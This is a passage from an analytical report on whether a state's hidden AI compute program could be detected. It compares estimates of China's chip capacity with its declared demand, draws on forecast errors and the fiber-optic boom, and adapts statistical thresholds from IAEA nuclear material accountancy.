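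Richardson and colleagues stress that the 48% is an initial estimate. They use investment as a stand-in for computing capacity, stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, and found few public records on projects in China. They could not identify any operator for 53% of the projects, which account for 36% of the value. If American companies ran some of those, their share would be higher. Even at 48%, about half of the recorded investment in data centers outside the United States could count as foreign capacity by location and as American capacity by operator.

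Declared demand comes from users, so a fair comparison would also count capacity by use. Use is harder to observe than location or ownership. Satellites and customs records reveal location, and company filings reveal much about ownership, but cloud companies often keep their rental agreements secret. Epoch AI's ownership data lists rented chips under the cloud company. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents Epoch AI's newer count of chips by user, which covers five leading developers.

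An observer may therefore compare the computing capacity inside a country with all the computing its users need, including what they use abroad. This error can hide a secret program as well as falsely suggest one. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese users can access about 1 million H100-equivalents abroad. If companies moved that much of their commercial work to Malaysia and elsewhere, the government could take over the chips this freed at home, and China's domestic capacity would still look too small for its declared demand.

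### How wide the error is

ChinaTalk's calculation is the most complete public attempt to add up everything China can use. It has four parts:

| Source of chips | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal foreign purchases | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Remote access abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
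| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The first three rows, which cover chips inside China, add up to about 1.8 million. That is close to the 1.6 million H100s implied by the official total for the end of 2025, if officials counted 16-bit operations. The agreement is weak confirmation, because nobody knows whether the official figure includes smuggled chips, and without them ChinaTalk's domestic total would be under 1.4 million.

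ChinaTalk's overall range is probably too wide for the 90% confidence it claims. The low and high ends are almost exactly the sums of the four low estimates and the four high estimates, respectively, and all four would rarely be wrong in the same direction at once. If the errors were independent, the range would narrow to roughly 2.2 to 4 million. But the ranges for smuggling and remote access depend on assumptions that a single news story can change, and ChinaTalk expects its total to be right only within an order of magnitude.

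ChinaTalk's companion article of the same title instead estimates how much computing Chinese companies would need to train and serve their models, and also arrives at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Its author calls this method less precise than counting chips and says both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out. Even if the demand estimate were exact, the range for supply would allow anything from a shortage of 1 million H100-equivalents to a surplus of 2 million.

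## Demand forecasts and announced projects, now and in the telecommunications boom

A published forecast could provide a baseline, which counts of chips and power cannot. If analysts predicted years ago how much AI computing a country would need, an observer could compare that prediction with current capacity and treat a large excess as abnormal. The errors in past forecasts could also help the observer estimate how large an excess ordinary misjudgment could explain.

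### Forecasts for China

In a 2023 report, International Data Corporation (IDC), an American market research company, and Inspur, a Chinese server maker, forecast that China's AI computing capacity would grow 33.9% a year, from 260 EFLOPS in 2022 to 1,117 EFLOPS in 2027, according to SHINE's *China's AI computing power to see robust growth* (2023). aifun.cc's *China Artificial Intelligence Computing Power Development Assessment Report 2025* gives a later forecast of 46.2% annual growth, reaching 2,781.9 EFLOPS in 2028. In September 2026, the two companies raised the forecast growth rate again, to 50.3% a year, and predicted 10,524.3 EFLOPS by 2030, Global Times reports.

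At the last revision's rate of 50.3%, China would have about 4,655 EFLOPS in 2028, two-thirds more than the 2025 edition predicted for that year. The difference is larger than the increase from 46.2% to 50.3% suggests because the old rate applied to 2023–2028 and the new one applies to 2025–2030, starting from a different level.

The table compares the forecasts with later figures. The 2023 edition's values for 2024 and 2025 assume steady growth at 33.9%.

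| Edition | Year forecast | Forecast (EFLOPS) | IDC's later figure | Official total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2024 | 466 | 725 (56% higher) | |
| 2023 | 2025 | 624 | 1,371 (120% higher) | 1,590 (155% higher) |
| 2025 | 2025 | 1,037 | 1,371 (32% higher) | 1,590 (53% higher) |
| 2025 | 2026 | 1,460 | 2,577 (76% higher) | 2,592 by September (77% higher) |

Actual capacity exceeded the forecasts made about a year ahead by a third to a half, and those made about two years ahead by 76% or more. The September 2026 forecast for that year was 2,576.5 EFLOPS, but China's official total was already 2,592 EFLOPS on September 30, according to WAM's *China's digital industry revenue rises 14.8%* (2026).

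Anyone who had used the 2025 edition as a baseline would therefore have found a surplus of about 1,130 EFLOPS in September 2026, equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s. Ordinary forecasting error produced this surplus, even though the series' publishers have good access to the Chinese server market.

IDC and Inspur also forecast capacity, not need. If a secret program's chips entered the national statistics, the next edition's forecast would start from a higher total and show more growth from there, so the baseline meant to reveal the program would include it.

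Forecasts of use avoid that problem but differ far more from one another. The China Telecom Research Institute expects China to process 100 quadrillion tokens in 2026 and more than 35 quintillion in 2030. Global Times (2026) describes this as nearly tenfold growth a year, but a 350-fold increase over four years is about 4.3-fold a year. Rao Shaoyang, a director at the institute, separately expects demand for computing power to grow nearly tenfold a year for the next two to three years.

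Under Rao's forecast, China would need about a hundred times as much computing in 2028 as in 2026, while IDC and Inspur's forecast implies only about twice as much capacity. At the past year's pace, China would reach the industry ministry's 2030 target of 9,800 EFLOPS in the spring of 2028. An observer who used that target to estimate demand would soon see a surplus, while one who accepted Rao's forecast would consider any capacity China could build necessary.

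### What OpenAI expects to need

OpenAI's forecasts of its own computing spending differ widely, although a company should be able to forecast its own needs better than outsiders can forecast a country's. OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that it would spend around $600 billion on computing through 2030, but the figure in its July presentation was $856 billion, 43% more (Stan, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, 2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026) gives a third figure, $665 billion for training and running models, from early 2026 documents. The figures may not cover exactly the same costs.

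The same article compares three of OpenAI's forecasts of its yearly cash flow:

| Year | Forecast in early 2025 | Forecast in the third quarter of 2025 | Forecast in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | −$8 billion | −$17 billion | −$25 billion |
| 2027 | −$20 billion | −$35 billion | −$57 billion |
| 2028 | −$11 billion | −$47 billion | −$85 billion |
| 2029 | +$12 billion | −$8 billion | −$51 billion |
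| 2030 | +$41 billion | +$38 billion | +$39 billion |

The expected loss for 2028 grew almost eightfold within a year, but the expected profit for 2030 barely changed, which suggests that the 2030 figure is more a target than a prediction. The early 2026 column adds up to a net outflow of $179 billion over the five years. OpenAI's forecast of that outflow had risen to $305 billion by May and fallen to $278 billion by July, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* (2026).

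OpenAI's 2025 results show the risk of deriving computing needs from revenue, since even a perfect revenue forecast would have led an observer to underestimate how much computing the company needed. Its revenue was $13.1 billion, within 1% of its forecast, and it had fewer weekly users than it wanted. But the cost of running its models quadrupled, and it had to buy expensive computing at short notice because customers used its services more than it had expected. Its gross margin was 33% instead of the planned 46%.

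These revisions affect what gets built. Powerstack (2026), a power-industry newsletter, reports that OpenAI and Oracle discussed expanding a Texas site from 1.2 to 2 gigawatts but gave up, partly because OpenAI's demand forecasts kept changing. The developer, Crusoe, lost its expected tenant for 800 megawatts, enough to power some 600,000 H100s, and Meta quickly showed interest. If Crusoe had already built the expansion, its capacity would have gone from meeting declared demand to being surplus, and perhaps back again, without any change in its purpose.

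### Forecasts of electricity use

Forecasts of electricity demand have been steadier. Goldman Sachs predicted in May 2024 that data centers worldwide would use 160% more power in 2030 than in 2023, according to one of its later publications. It raised the forecast to 165% in *AI to drive 165% increase in data center power demand by 2030* (2025) and to 175% in *Is There Enough Data Center Capacity for AI?* (2025). Webull's *AI Power Boom Is 'Accelerating'* reports a further increase to 220%. Across these forecasts, the total expected for 2030 rose by about 23%, from 2.6 to 3.2 times the 2023 level. Nobody can yet compare them with the outcome. Even knowing a country's power consumption to within 25% would help little in estimating how many chips it has, because the number of chips that a gigawatt supports is still so uncertain.

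Forecasts of data-center capacity have changed more. In February 2025 Goldman Sachs expected 122 gigawatts of data centers worldwide by the end of 2030. Eleven months later the property company JLL forecast in its *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* (2026) that nearly 100 gigawatts would be added between 2026 and 2030, doubling the world's capacity to almost 200. By May 2026 another Goldman Sachs team expected the United States alone to have about 95 gigawatts by the end of 2027.

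That American forecast, in Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026), also illustrates how a demand forecast can depend on supply. The analysts collected construction schedules, estimated total capacity and assumed that data centers would use 70% of it:

95 gigawatts × 0.70 ≈ 66 gigawatts of demand in 2027

This is a reasonable way to estimate the load on power plants. But if a builder adds an unnecessary data center to the schedule, the estimate of "demand" rises by 70% of that data center's capacity. Comparing American capacity with this estimate would always show a 30% surplus, because the analysts set demand at 70% of capacity.

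Goldman Sachs also expects only about half of the capacity due within two years to open on time. It is unclear from the published article whether the 95-gigawatt figure already accounts for such delays. If it does not, and half of the roughly 50 gigawatts of additions open late, capacity at the end of 2027 would be about 70 gigawatts and demand about 49.

Some forecasters publish ranges instead of single numbers. *Load Growth Is Here to Stay but Are Data Centers* (2024), a comparison of 13 projections by the consultancy E3, cites a Boston Consulting Group estimate that American data centers would need 60 to 90 gigawatts more power in 2030 than in 2023. Goldman Sachs' scenarios of December 2025 range from a shortage through 2030 to an occupancy of about 80% by the end of the decade. If the world then had 122 gigawatts of data-center capacity, 24 would be empty at 80% occupancy, as much as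 SemiAnalysis counts in all of China. Some vacancy is normal, and occupancy was around 85% in 2023, but the extra five percentage points of vacancy would amount to about 6 gigawatts of surplus without any hidden AI program.

### Why efficiency can raise or lower demand

Forecasts of computing demand are unstable partly because the same service needs less computing each year, as developers find better algorithms and train smaller models to do the work of larger ones. Prices fall too. Chen Jing, of a Chinese research society for technology strategy, told Global Times that the prices developers charge for access to their models had dropped by roughly 90% worldwide, with Chinese models such as DeepSeek leading the decline.

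Whether a gain in efficiency reduces the total need depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices. Suppose that a new algorithm does the same work with 1/k of the computing, and that the price falls in proportion. If ε is the price elasticity of demand, a measure of that response, use grows by a factor of k^ε. The computing required then changes by:

k^ε ÷ k = k^(ε − 1)

For a tenfold gain in efficiency, fairly small differences in elasticity have large effects:

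| Elasticity | Change in use | Change in computing needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 times as much | Half as much |
| 1.0 | 10 times as much | No change |
| 1.3 | 20 times as much | Twice as much |

Economists call the last case the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's consumption of coal. China's use of AI since 2024 resembles it. Daily token use grew more than a thousandfold in little over two years, so even if each token came to need only a tenth as much computing, the total computing needed would have grown more than a hundredfold. This growth can't be used to measure the elasticity of demand, because over the same period companies also introduced products such as *agents*, multi-step programs that use more tokens than chatbots at any price.

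The rate of algorithmic progress is just as uncertain. Published estimates range from about threefold to about sixtyfold a year. If China's token use grows 4.3-fold a year, as the China Telecom Research Institute expects, the computing needed would grow by 44% a year at the low rate, close to the 42% yearly growth in capacity that IDC and Inspur expect after 2026. At the high rate, the computing needed would fall by 93% in the first year, and nearly all of China's capacity would become surplus.

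Investors faced this question in January 2025, when DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released a model that rivaled leading American ones and reported a very low training cost. They worried that companies were building data centers for work that would soon need much less computing. In Goldman Sachs' February 2025 forecast, the analyst James Schneider pointed out that efficiency could also lead companies to spend less on construction, reducing the risk he saw of an oversupply in 2027 and beyond. His colleague Alberto Gandolfi thought it unclear whether DeepSeek was good or bad news for European data centers.

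The forecasts rose over the next year and a half. Goldman Sachs raised its estimate of power demand twice, and IDC and Inspur raised their figure for China's 2026 capacity by three-quarters. These revisions fit the view that cheaper AI increases total use, but they do not prove that DeepSeek caused any of the increase. An observer who had lowered the demand baseline in early 2025 to allow for greater efficiency would have mistaken much of the later construction for unexplained surplus.

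### Announced projects

Companies also declare future demand by announcing data centers, often before they have money, electricity or a tenant. *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026), a report for the research firm Sightline Climate, counts 190 gigawatts in 777 large projects announced since 2024. At least 16 gigawatts were due to open in 2026, but only about 5 were under construction that February. The other 11 showed no visible progress, although a data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. Wang expected 30–50% of the capacity due in 2026 to be late, up from 26% in 2025.

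Sightline Climate (2026) describes this estimate as one of global capacity, but journalists turned it into a claim that half of America's planned data centers faced delay or cancellation. Sims (2026), for instance, applied it to the United States in *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays*.

SemiAnalysis also rejects the underlying data. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) report in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction in the United States. Over six months, SemiAnalysis changed its forecast for data centers that hyperscalers build themselves in North America by only about 1%. SemiAnalysis sells a competing database, so it has an interest in discrediting Sightline Climate's. But a third count also supports a higher figure. Arnold (2026) estimates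 in *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* that over 23 gigawatts are under construction worldwide, though this includes sites due after 2026.

Both sides agree that many announced projects are never built. Knuhtsen and colleagues cite Data City, a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Texas whose first 300 megawatts were due in 2026. Satellite images show no construction, and the developer's website has little more than a contact button.

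Requests for electricity exaggerate demand further, because developers often file several for one project. If a company wants to build one 500-megawatt data center and applies to four utilities, the utilities' forecasts add up to 2 gigawatts of new demand. The consultancy Grid Strategies estimates that American utilities may overstate data center demand by as much as 40%, according to Canary Media.

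Texas has the most extreme queue. In April 2026 its grid operator was assessing requests from large users for more than 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the state's record demand. Data centers accounted for about 357 gigawatts, or over 87% of the total. Knuhtsen and colleagues judge 311 gigawatts of this data center demand to be phantom, which leaves about 46 gigawatts, or 13%. New requests slowed after Texas began requiring applicants to prove that they controlled a site and to pay at least $100,000 for the study of each request.

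Estimates for the whole country are less drastic. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie found that the disclosed American pipeline grew from 93 to 241 gigawatts during 2025, according to T&D World's *U.S. Data Center Development Faces New Challenges Amid Slowing Growth* (2026). Builders completed 8.5 gigawatts that year, by Goldman Sachs' count, while the pipeline grew by 148. Sightline Climate, now called Currence, expects roughly half of announced American capacity never to be built, according to CTVC's *The IPO boom is back, baby!*. Analysts at the research firm Bernstein consider only about 35% of planned facilities feasible, according to Christian's *There Are Signs of Serious Trouble in the Data Center Industry* (2026).

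| Estimate by | Projects | Share likely to be real |
|---|---|---|
| Sightline Climate | Due worldwide in 2026 | 50–70% on time |
| Goldman Sachs | Due in the United States within one year | About 60% on time |
| Goldman Sachs | Due in the United States within two years | About 50% on time |
| Currence | Announced in the United States | About half ever built |
| Bernstein | Planned facilities | About 35% feasible |
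| Wood Mackenzie | Disclosed in the United States, end of 2025 | 33% under active development |
| Knuhtsen and colleagues | Data center requests in Texas, April 2026 | About 13% |

A late project can still open, so the estimates of delay are consistent with the more pessimistic estimates of completion. A baseline drawn from announcements could be two to eight times too high, depending on the stage at which an observer counts projects. This error makes concealment easier, because a government that listed every announced project as declared demand could build a secret data center and remain far below its declared total.

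Delays can cause false alarms even under a test that only compares chips with the data-center space available for them. Oracle told investors that a campus in New Mexico would be ready for customers in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect it to be ready in 2029, because regulators blocked its gas pipeline. If Oracle or its customers had ordered chips for the original date, those chips could spend two years in storage or in undeclared buildings. The columnist Chris Bryant, cited in The Week's *Data centers*, warns that AI companies could end up with more chips than their working data centers can hold. An inspector could still resolve the discrepancy by asking to see where the chips are stored.

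### The telecommunications boom

In the late 1990s, telephone and Internet companies laid fiber-optic cables in the mistaken belief that Internet traffic was doubling every three or four months, which would mean growth of 1,500% or 700% a year. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T Labs, examined this belief in several papers. In *Internet growth*, he found that traffic on the main American networks had been growing by about 100% a year since 1997.

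The difference compounds quickly:

| Growth of traffic | After one year | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every year (measured) | 2 times | 16 times |
| Doubling every four months (claimed) | 8 times | 4,096 times |
| Doubling every three months (claimed) | 16 times | 65,536 times |

Odlyzko showed that simple arithmetic could have exposed the error. At the end of 1994, the American Internet backbone carried about 15 terabytes a month. Had traffic doubled every three months until the end of 2000, it would have grown almost 17-million-fold. That would have meant 1.5 million bits per second, day and night, for each of 500 million users, a generous estimate of their number. Most users had modems limited to 28,000 bits per second and were connected for less than an hour a day.

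Internet traffic did double roughly every 100 days in 1995 and 1996, and people kept repeating the figure after growth had slowed. In 1998 the Commerce Department reported that traffic was doubling every 100 days, according to Neowin's *Wildly optimistic data drove telecoms to build fiber glut*. In late 2000 the head of Level 3 Communications, a network builder, told financial analysts that the supply of fiber could not possibly meet demand within the next few years. The chairman of the London Internet Exchange said that its traffic doubled about every 100 days, but the exchange's own statistics showed that doubling took more than 200 days.

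More than a dozen companies relied on this figure to build expensive networks. Each may have planned sensibly for its share of the traffic it expected, but together they built far too much. When Odlyzko presented his conclusions in *Internet growth myths*, he stated that there was a fiber glut and that it would take a long time to absorb.

The time needed to fill an overbuilt network depends on how far capacity exceeds traffic. If traffic doubles every year and nobody builds more, traffic fills the network after log₂(capacity ÷ traffic) years. If builders start with the right capacity and then expand for two years as if traffic were growing eightfold annually, capacity rises 64-fold and traffic fourfold. The network is then 16 times too large and takes another four years to fill. If only one fiber strand in twenty carried data, the wait would be a little over four years. It could be longer,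 because better equipment at the ends of a cable lets the strands already in use carry more.

The telecommunications glut appeared even though demand was still growing. Odlyzko's later paper *Internet Traffic Growth* finds that traffic kept growing at close to 100% a year. The fast growth of AI revenue in 2026 is therefore compatible with overbuilding, if the builders expect even faster growth.

Low use was also sometimes deliberate. Odlyzko studied the link between the Swiss academic network and the United States from May 1996 to February 2001. Traffic grew about 20-fold (88% a year) and capacity about 100-fold (165% a year), so the share in use fell by a factor of five. The network's managers bought the extra capacity for speed, because data moves faster over an uncrowded link. As capacity became cheaper, users preferred to have plenty to spare. Odlyzko compared this to people who bought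 fast personal computers and left them idle more than 99% of the time. AI companies have a similar reason to keep spare chips, since customers want quick answers at busy hours.

The telecommunications boom is a clear counterexample to the mismatch inference's premise that civilian actors do not build far beyond need. An observer in 2001 who compared America's fiber with its Internet traffic would have found an enormous surplus and might have suspected a secret government network. The explanation was the claim about how fast traffic was doubling, which investors, executives and officials had repeated without checking. Odlyzko traced the claim to the telecommunications company WorldCom and its Internet subsidiary UUNet, but when he later asked network engineers about it, they gave him many different accounts of what had happened.

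### How chips differ from fiber

Buried fiber remains useful for decades, so owners of surplus fiber can wait for traffic to catch up. But AI chips improve so quickly that owners of surplus chips may have to scrap them before demand arrives. Data-center buildings and power connections last longer than chips, so they are more like fiber.

A long-lasting surplus is harder to explain innocently for chips than for fiber. A single bad forecast could explain cables that are still unused ten years later, but it could explain idle chips for only a few years, after which someone would have to buy replacements to maintain the surplus. If a buyer kept ordering chips while existing ones sat idle, those orders would need a different explanation, as Iraq's further orders of growth media did. That explanation could still be innocent, because a government may keep subsidizing data centers to support local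 chip makers or raise regional output.

Idle chips are also more useful to a hidden program than idle fiber because they can train models. A commercial AI cluster can switch to secret work within hours if its owner agrees. The telecommunications boom can show that a surplus had an innocent origin, but it is little help in predicting whether surplus chips would stay in innocent use.

Telecommunications companies overestimated traffic, whereas IDC and Inspur have so far underestimated Chinese computing capacity. Rapid building in China does not confirm that demand was higher than expected, because capacity also outgrew traffic throughout the fiber boom. Odlyzko could determine whether Internet demand matched expectations because some networks published their traffic in bytes, and every byte takes up the same space on a cable. Token counts do not measure demand for computing in the same way,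 because the amount of computing per token varies.

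## Statistical tests: how large a hidden program would have to be

Nobody can measure a country's computing capacity or demand exactly, but a large enough gap between them would be hard to explain as measurement error. Iraq bought nearly two hundred times as much growth medium as its hospitals used in a year, so even a tenfold error in the estimate of hospital use would not have explained the purchase. A statistical test can show how large the gap would have to be for AI computing.

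The test uses a ratio:

R = estimated capacity ÷ capacity needed for declared demand

The observer chooses a *threshold* and flags any country whose ratio exceeds it. A *false alarm* occurs when a country without a hidden program is flagged, and a *missed detection* when a country with one is not. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed detections, so the observer needs better measurements to reduce both.

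Nuclear inspectors face the same choice. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert material from civilian nuclear plants to weapons. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, report that the IAEA's outside advisers recommend at least a 90–95% chance of detecting a diversion and a false alarm rate below 5%. They add that plant operators who get too many false alarms may ignore them or switch off the detection system.

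### The threshold for computing capacity

The error sizes used in this calculation are illustrative. Estimates of computing tend to be wrong by a factor rather than a fixed amount, so the calculation uses natural logarithms. On this scale, an error of 0.25 means about two-thirds of estimates fall within a factor of e^0.25, or 1.28, of the true value.

Suppose the error is 0.25 for capacity and 0.40 for demand. Suppose also that the errors are independent and normally distributed, and that a country without a hidden program has a true ratio of 1.

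1. The combined error is √(0.25² + 0.40²) = 0.47.
2. A normally distributed estimate lands more than 1.645 standard errors too high only 5% of the time. To limit false alarms to 5%, the observer therefore sets the threshold at e^(1.645 × 0.47), or about 2.2.
3. If a program raised the true ratio exactly to 2.2, the observer would miss it half the time, because the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. For 95% detection, the true ratio has to be another 1.645 standard errors higher, at e^(3.29 × 0.47), or about 4.7.

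A hidden program would therefore have to raise the country's ratio 4.7-fold. Declared uses would then need about 21% of the country's capacity, and the program would have the other 79%.

If anything, the assumed errors are too small. ChinaTalk's 90% range for the computing capacity available to China, 1.8–4.8 million H100-equivalents, corresponds to an error of about 0.30. A demand error of 0.40 means the observer's estimate is within a factor of two of the true value about nine times in ten. But China's daily token count in March 2026 could have required from 81 to 2,946 EFLOPS, depending on the model and its efficiency.

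The table shows how the result changes with the combined error. The last column applies the result to China's official total for June 2026, which is about 2.2 million H100s if that total counts 16-bit operations.

| Combined error | Threshold | Rise in the ratio for 95% detection | Program's share of national capacity | Size of program in China (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.014 | 1.02 | 1.05-fold | 4.5% | 100,000 |
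| 0.10 | 1.2 | 1.4-fold | 28% | 620,000 |
| 0.47 | 2.2 | 4.7-fold | 79% | 1.7 million |

A program with 100,000 H100-equivalents would use less than 5% of that total, or about 9% if the total counts 8-bit operations. With a combined error of 0.47, the test would flag a program using 5% of capacity about 6% of the time, compared with 5% for a country with no program. Even a program using half of the country's capacity would go undetected more often than not.

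Looser standards only slightly reduce the size at which a hidden program becomes detectable. If the observer accepted a 20% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, the program would still have to use about 55% of national capacity. Checking ten innocent countries annually would then produce an average of two false alarms a year, instead of one every two years.

Countries without hidden programs also differ in how much they overbuild. This variation widens the range of normal ratios just as measurement error does, so better measurements would solve only part of the problem. If the variation amounted to 0.50 on the same scale, a hidden program would have to raise the ratio 5.2-fold to be detected, even if the observer knew capacity and demand exactly. With the measurement errors included, it would have to raise the ratio 9.6-fold.

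The test assumes that the observer has counted the hidden program's chips. If the chips are in a building nobody has found, they do not raise the estimate of capacity, and the test cannot detect the program, however large it is.

### How much a flag should raise suspicion

If a test detects 80% of hidden programs, the chance that a flagged country has one can still differ from 80%, because it also depends on how common hidden programs are and how often countries without them have large surpluses.

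Suppose that 50 of 1,000 assessments of countries (5%) involve a hidden program. The test flags 40 of those 50. If 5% of the other 950 involve a large innocent surplus, the test also flags about 48 of them, and a flagged country has a 46% chance of having a program (40 out of 88). If 60% of the 950 involve such a surplus, the test flags 570 of them, and the chance is about 7% (40 out of 610). These inputs are also illustrative.

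The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable an observation is if a hidden program exists than if none does. The ratio is 16 (80% ÷ 5%) when innocent surpluses are rare, but about 1.3 (80% ÷ 60%) when they are common, in which case a flag hardly changes the odds.

| Probability of a program before the flag | After the flag, if 5% of innocent countries have surpluses | After the flag, if 60% do |
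|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 1% |
| 5% | 46% | 7% |
| 20% | 80% | 25% |

If innocent surpluses are common, two observers who disagreed about a country before the flag will disagree almost as much afterwards.

There is no good estimate of how often innocent surpluses occur. The fiber-optic boom and China's local data centers show that they happen, but two cases are not enough to estimate a rate. The rate probably also changes with the market, and would be higher in the predicted glut of 2028 than in the shortage of late 2026.

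The assumed detection rate of 80% is also generous. With a combined error of 0.47 and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test reaches it only for programs that use about 69% of a country's capacity. For a program of 100,000 H100-equivalents in China, a flag would raise the probability that the program exists from 5% to 6%. No flag would leave it at about 5%, so the test could not clear a country either.

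### Nuclear material accountancy

Nuclear inspectors have the same statistical problem, although their measurements are far better. The problem is most serious at reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. The operator starts with the amount of plutonium in stock at the beginning of an accounting period, adds what has arrived and subtracts what has left. The result should match a physical inventory at the end of the period, and any difference is called *material unaccounted for*. Theft or diversion could cause a difference, but so could powder stuck in the equipment, waste that is hard to measure or an error in the books. The IAEA aims to detect a loss of 8 kg of plutonium, roughly enough for a bomb.

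In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued in *Are IAEA Safeguards on Bulk-Handling Facilities Effective?* that inspectors could not do this at large plants. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, sets out the calculation. The smallest loss that accountancy can be expected to detect is:

E = 3.29 × relative measurement error × plutonium processed between inventories

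As in the computing example, the factor of 3.29 is the sum of 1.645 for the 5% false alarm rate and 1.645 for 95% detection. Miller applied the formula to the Rokkasho plant in Japan, designed to process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. With a measurement error of 1% and one inventory a year, E was 246 kg, enough for more than 30 bombs.

The standard error in Miller's example is about 75 kg, nearly ten times the amount in a bomb. A yearly balance would therefore flag a loss of 8 kg only about 6% of the time, which is about the same as the chance of flagging 100,000 H100-equivalents in China. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly warned that 200–300 kg of Japan's plutonium could remain unaccounted for each year, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Proposed Nuclear Trade Agreement with Japan*.

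Governments were more confident than Miller. In June 1990 a British minister told Parliament that the government had "full confidence" in the IAEA's arrangements and that the agency had reported no evidence of diversion (Hansard 1990). But a system that would miss most small diversions would usually produce no evidence of them even if some had occurred.

James Lovett, a former IAEA official, gave a more technical assessment the same year in the American Physical Society's *Physics and Society* (1990). He agreed that existing safeguards were not effective but thought they could be, and considered most of the remaining problems political. The IAEA was still judging large plants against a goal of 250 kg, based on the measurement methods of the late 1960s. Lovett estimated that an error of 0.3% was achievable, which would reduce the figure to 75 kg. He expected a larger improvement from *near-real-time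 accountancy*, in which operators estimate the plutonium inside the plant every few days from measurements in its storage tanks. According to one study he cited, this method could detect a loss of 18 kg over a week or 24 kg over a year, even with a 1% error.

Lyman was more doubtful. A full physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so frequent balances have to rely on less certain measurements of material still in process. The IAEA's expected error for a reprocessing plant was still 1% in 2001. At Thorp, a British plant whose operator had described its near-real-time system as fully operational, a leak of solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium went unnoticed for eight months, until the plant's safeguards department found a discrepancy. The accounts revealed the leak before any safety instrument did, but much too late to meet the IAEA's goal of detecting a loss within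 a month.

The designers of the safeguards at Rokkasho accepted that measurement would not be enough. Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, write that the available measurements were always known to be too insensitive to detect the diversion of one bomb's worth statistically. The IAEA therefore added other checks:

- more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems, some of which follow the solutions through the plant's tanks;
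- about 70 surveillance cameras;
- a laboratory at the site where inspectors analyze their own samples;
- partial inventories about every ten days;
- random samples and visits at short notice.

These checks look for signs that the plant is not operating as declared, so they do not depend entirely on an exact balance. They are expensive, and Ehinger and Johnson still consider trained on-site inspectors the most valuable resource. Kuperman and colleagues note that cameras and seals cannot cover many parts of a reprocessing plant because of its maze of pipes, valves and tanks. Lyman adds that the safeguards team at Rokkasho credited its success above all to cooperation from the operator and the Japanese government, which inspectors could not expect from a state with something to hide.

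Inspectors can also investigate a discrepancy until they find the cause. By 1994 a plutonium fuel factory at Tokai, in Japan, had about 69 kg of plutonium unaccounted for. The operator suspected that the material was stuck in its equipment, but its measurements of that material had an uncertainty of about 15%, or 10 kg, which was more than enough for a bomb. The operator removed, cleaned and replaced the equipment, at a cost of $100 million, and by November 1996 had reduced the discrepancy to less than 10 kg.

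Plutonium accountancy compares two measurements of the same material, and if nothing is missing, the difference should be zero apart from measurement error, so inspectors do not have to estimate how much plutonium Japan needs. Their instruments are much more precise than any estimate of AI demand. Chemical analysis typically has an uncertainty of 0.1–1% and radiation measurements 1–10%, according to Nuclear Engineering International. If the computing test had a combined error of 1%, it could detect a program of about 70,000 H100-equivalents in China.

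Even perfect accounting at declared nuclear plants would not reveal a secret one. After inspectors uncovered Iraq's hidden nuclear program in 1991, Miller (1991) wrote to The New York Review of Books calling for the IAEA to make special inspections part of its standard practice. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reached a similar conclusion in *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (June 1995). According to the summary in the office's *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995), that report found that detecting misuse at known sites dealt with only part of the problem, and probably not the most important part.

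### Other countries and earlier years as a baseline

An observer who cannot calculate a country's normal demand could try comparing it with similar countries instead. This works well for uranium enrichment because reactors of the same type work in the same way. South Korea's reactors, for example, need almost exactly as much enrichment per gigawatt as the general rule predicts.

For computing, the comparison can increase the error. The observer now has two uncertain ratios, and if their errors are independent, the combined error rises from 0.47 to 0.67. A hidden program would then have to raise the ratio about ninefold. The comparison improves the test only if the errors have a correlation above 0.5, for example because the observer has misjudged the computing needed per token by the same factor in both countries. Even at a correlation of 0.9, the program would have to raise the ratio about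 twofold, which would take half of the country's capacity.

The obvious peers for such a comparison are the United States and China, the two largest builders. But China has smuggled chips and idle local data centers, so the errors in the two countries' figures probably have much less in common than that. More peers would give a better idea of the normal ratio but would not reduce the error in the suspected country's figures. The peers might also have hidden programs, in which case the observer would treat the resulting surplus as normal.

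Analysts can also get around the problem by comparing a country with its own past. If they miss the same share of smuggled chips every year, that error cancels out. Nuclear statisticians use such comparisons to detect slow losses. In his article for the American Physical Society, Lovett describes Page's test, which adds up the successive discrepancies at a plant to detect a change in the trend. He thought its high sensitivity might be its biggest problem.

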